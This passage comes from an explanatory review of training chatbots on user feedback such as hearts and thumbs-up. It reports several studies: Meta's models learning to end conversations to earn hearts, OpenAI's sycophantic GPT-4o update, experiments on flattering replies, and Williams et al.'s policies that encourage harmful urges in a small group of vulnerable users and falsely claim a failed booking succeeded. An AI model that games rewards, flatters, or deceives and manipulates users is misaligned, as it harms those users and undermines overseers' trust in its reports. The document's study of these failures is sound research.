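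Each user reaction applies to a single response, with no second response for comparison. To measure the effect of this, the researchers took Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful responses, randomly kept one response from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at ordering pairs than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew.

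The heart classifier predicted reactions well. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Ten versions of the chatbot also answered the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average classifier score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried it. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the classifier stays reliable when a policy optimises against it.

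The classifier was biased towards some unsafe responses because users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one. It was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety and differed only in the weight on the heart classifier. In a live test, Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

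| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts (%) | Helpfulness score | Unsafe responses (%) | Wrongful refusals (%) | Responses with "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4 | 14.9 | 0.72 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7 | 1.46 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28 | 1.28 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 2.8 |

The 28 per cent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 19 to 37 per cent, and the moderate version's is 1 to 19 per cent. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one person usually sends several, so the true uncertainty is larger and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

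The paper's introduction says that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both got worse in the results. The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because a score learned from comparisons has no fixed zero. The aggressive version's score fell by 0.25, which in the Bradley-Terry model means that the baseline's response would win about 56 per cent of comparisons against that version and 52 per cent against the moderate one.

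The live test measured hearts but not return visits. Even if the earlier correlation were entirely causal, the aggressive version's extra 0.028 percentage points of hearts would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02 per cent. The experiment provides good evidence that developers can increase immediate reactions, but almost no evidence of a lasting increase in user satisfaction.

Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, the uses that had also received most hearts in the training data. The responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

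They also contained more farewells. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts learned to end conversations, and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One response to a greeting said that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye again at every turn. A typical closing line was "Bye! Sending Love!"

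This is over-optimisation of a reward that reflected the stage of the conversation as well as the quality of the answer. The researchers suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, like the conditional length reward described earlier. They left that for later work and instead kept the weight on hearts low.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with similar signals. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

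OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

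The update passed most of the checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Live test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The live test was unlikely to show that the release was a mistake, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measure much the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win under the new reward. Meta's proposal to screen new models with its heart classifier has the same weakness, so its researchers recommend using the classifier only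 alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when live tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain in either account how it would measure this.

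The episode is limited evidence about thumbs feedback because OpenAI gave no figures, changed several things at once, and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. A controlled comparison would need two models that differed only in the thumbs reward, as Meta's did.

### What flattering answers do to people

Researchers had noticed sycophancy well before this update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs. Both groups found some evidence that RLHF contributes to this tendency, but it was unclear how much of it was already present after pretraining.

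Those studies mostly looked at agreement with explicit claims. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, examined approval of the user's own conduct. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had said yes. Eleven language models, all from 2025 or earlier, sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases on average. When the models took a clear position on a separate set of potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent a document, they endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

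The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite.

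Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one.

| Question | Written quarrel, first experiment | Written quarrel, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Should I apologise or make amends? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
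| Would I use this source again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated approving replies higher, although those replies left them less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who used the ratings as a reward would therefore train the model to give approving replies. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones.

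In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants who were told it came from an AI system trusted the source less, but the reply's approval influenced them just as much. Whether the reply's tone was warmer or more neutral also made no difference to how participants judged the quarrel.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval, and neither condition was balanced, so some of the difference may come from the effect of criticism rather than flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which made a middle condition difficult to create. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The last row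 of the table records participants' intention to return, and people don't always do what they intend.

Each participant used only one version of the model, so the ratings measure how people judge an approving reply without a comparison. Users usually give thumbs and hearts without a comparison too. The approving replies tended to ignore the other person in the quarrel, which an annotator might notice when seeing both versions' replies side by side.

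### Manipulating the users who respond to it

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could teach a model to treat some users differently, which would be harder to notice than flattering everyone. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and their ratings. They trained it with KTO, which resembles DPO but needs only single responses marked good or bad. After each round, the updated policy held new conversations, which were rated and used for the next round of training.

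The researchers set up four situations:

| Situation | What earned a thumbs up | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Hearing no mention of the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
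| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Every simulated user in these experiments rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most were independent and rewarded sound advice, while as few as 2 per cent were gullible or dependent and rewarded encouragement. The policy learned to encourage harmful urges in the second group while giving the others proper advice.

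Even such a small group matters, because a policy can learn to respond to it differently. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other 2 approve only of encouragement. Sound advice for everyone earns 98 thumbs up, and encouragement for everyone earns 2. A policy that can identify the 2 users from their prompts can earn all 100 by encouraging them and giving everyone else sound advice. In the college admissions example described earlier, the minority's wishes were lost because the reward model couldn't distinguish between users. Here the policy harms the minority by giving them the encouragement they reward.

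The cue was a description of the user's character in the prompt. The effect persisted when the description no longer called these users gullible. A real chatbot could find similar cues in earlier messages or in its stored memory of a user. OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

The researchers tested two common remedies. First, they mixed public safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. The model did score better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. Second, they used GPT-4o mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about the booking and instead discourage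 the user from travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and they rewarded harm because the researchers had instructed them to. The study therefore shows how such feedback affects training, but not how common it is. In Meta's experiment, which used heart reactions from real users, the effect was much milder, and unsafe responses rose by at most 1.4 percentage points. That experiment also included separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which the simulation lacked. But Meta's researchers broke their results down by topic and not by type of user, and an average over a million prompts would not reveal a change that affected 2 per cent of people.

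Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

### Comparison with social media feeds

Social media companies have trained ranking models on users' behaviour for much longer. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ordered tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a list of the newest tweets.

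Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter users preferred the tweets that the platform's algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets overall, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

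The gap between engagement and stated preference was clearest for political posts. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm showed them more such posts when they replied. The same gap could appear with chatbots if developers trained them on conversation length or number of visits.

Hearts and thumbs up express approval, so they are closer to the survey answers than to replies or lingering, and training a chatbot on them is unlikely to reward it for making people angry with it. The survey results suggest a risk of sycophancy instead. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's stated preferences. The new lists contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what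 they want to see removed some of the harm of engagement ranking but kept the preference for agreement that also makes chatbots sycophantic.

When tweets were rated equally, favouring those without hostility greatly reduced attacks on the other side. This tie-break is a small version of adding a separate criterion to the reward. The pool held only twenty tweets per person, and a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

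The comparison with feeds also fails because a feed can only select existing posts. A chatbot writes its own text, so training can produce whatever wording earns the most approval for a particular question, including wording that no person would have written. It also replies to one person about that person's own problems, which few posts in a feed do. Still, research on feeds gives a reason not to assume lasting damage. Milli and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing political side.

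### The case for learning from users

Users know what their question was for and whether the answer met that need. Annotators follow guidelines to judge answers to other people's questions, and have no use for the answers themselves. Users also ask about things that the guideline writers may not think of. These are good reasons to collect user feedback, but it doesn't have to be a score for the policy to maximise.

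In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew feedback from users' messages in 148,715 public conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 searched the messages for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out an error or asking for a revision. About 13 per cent of the conversations contained at least one sign. GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

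The researchers then built preference pairs for DPO, using the response that had drawn a complaint as the rejected one. For the preferred one, GPT-4 summarised what the user had wanted, such as a shorter and more direct answer, and wrote a new response to fit that summary. The researchers also told it to keep the response safe. This gave 20,281 pairs. In a second version of the data, the model being trained wrote both responses, using the summary only for the preferred one.

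For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used data set in which GPT-4 decides which response is better. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before training (%) | Own responses: users' feedback (%) | Own responses: GPT-4's choice (%) | GPT-4's responses: users' feedback (%) | GPT-4's responses: GPT-4's choice (%) |
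|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 28.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 40.6 |

Training on users' feedback did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by one to three points. It was ahead in all six on Arena-Hard, sometimes by less than half a point. Shi and colleagues say it consistently beat the alternative, but it was behind in three of the six on AlpacaEval 2 without the adjustment for length. Training on either data set produced most of the improvement over the original models.

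The feedback may not explain all of the remaining difference. The prompts in WildFeedback are real conversations averaging 929 tokens, while those in UltraFeedback come from collections of instructions and average 159. Training on realistic prompts might help regardless of who judges the responses. To test this, GPT-4 would have to choose between responses to the WildFeedback prompts without seeing the users' feedback.

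Another test used 540 held-out requests on which users had complained. GPT-4 compared two Llama models trained on responses it had written, one using users' feedback and the other using GPT-4's choices. The model trained on users' feedback won 45.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 38.8 per cent, with the rest tied. Its share of wins rose to 50.8 per cent when GPT-4 also had a list of what each user had wanted. A judge without that list seems to miss part of what users care about, which supports the argument that human or automatic annotators are poor substitutes for users. However, GPT-4 wrote both the lists and the training responses, so the 50.8 per cent figure partly measures how well the model learned GPT-4's reading of the complaints.

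WildFeedback uses complaints to learn what was wrong with an answer. A complaint that a date is wrong or a question went unanswered identifies something to fix, whereas a policy can earn a heart reaction by being cheerful. But complaints come from an unusual group of conversations. Signs of dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 and signs of satisfaction in 5,447, so the data may represent a dissatisfied minority.

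Complaints can also be unreasonable. Some users in the data wanted unfiltered or explicit answers, and Shi and colleagues warn that their safety instruction won't catch every such case. In the medicine example, someone who hoped to hear that stopping the treatment was fine might reply to answer A by asking for something more positive. A new response that satisfied this request would be closer to C, so developers still need to check its accuracy separately before training on it.
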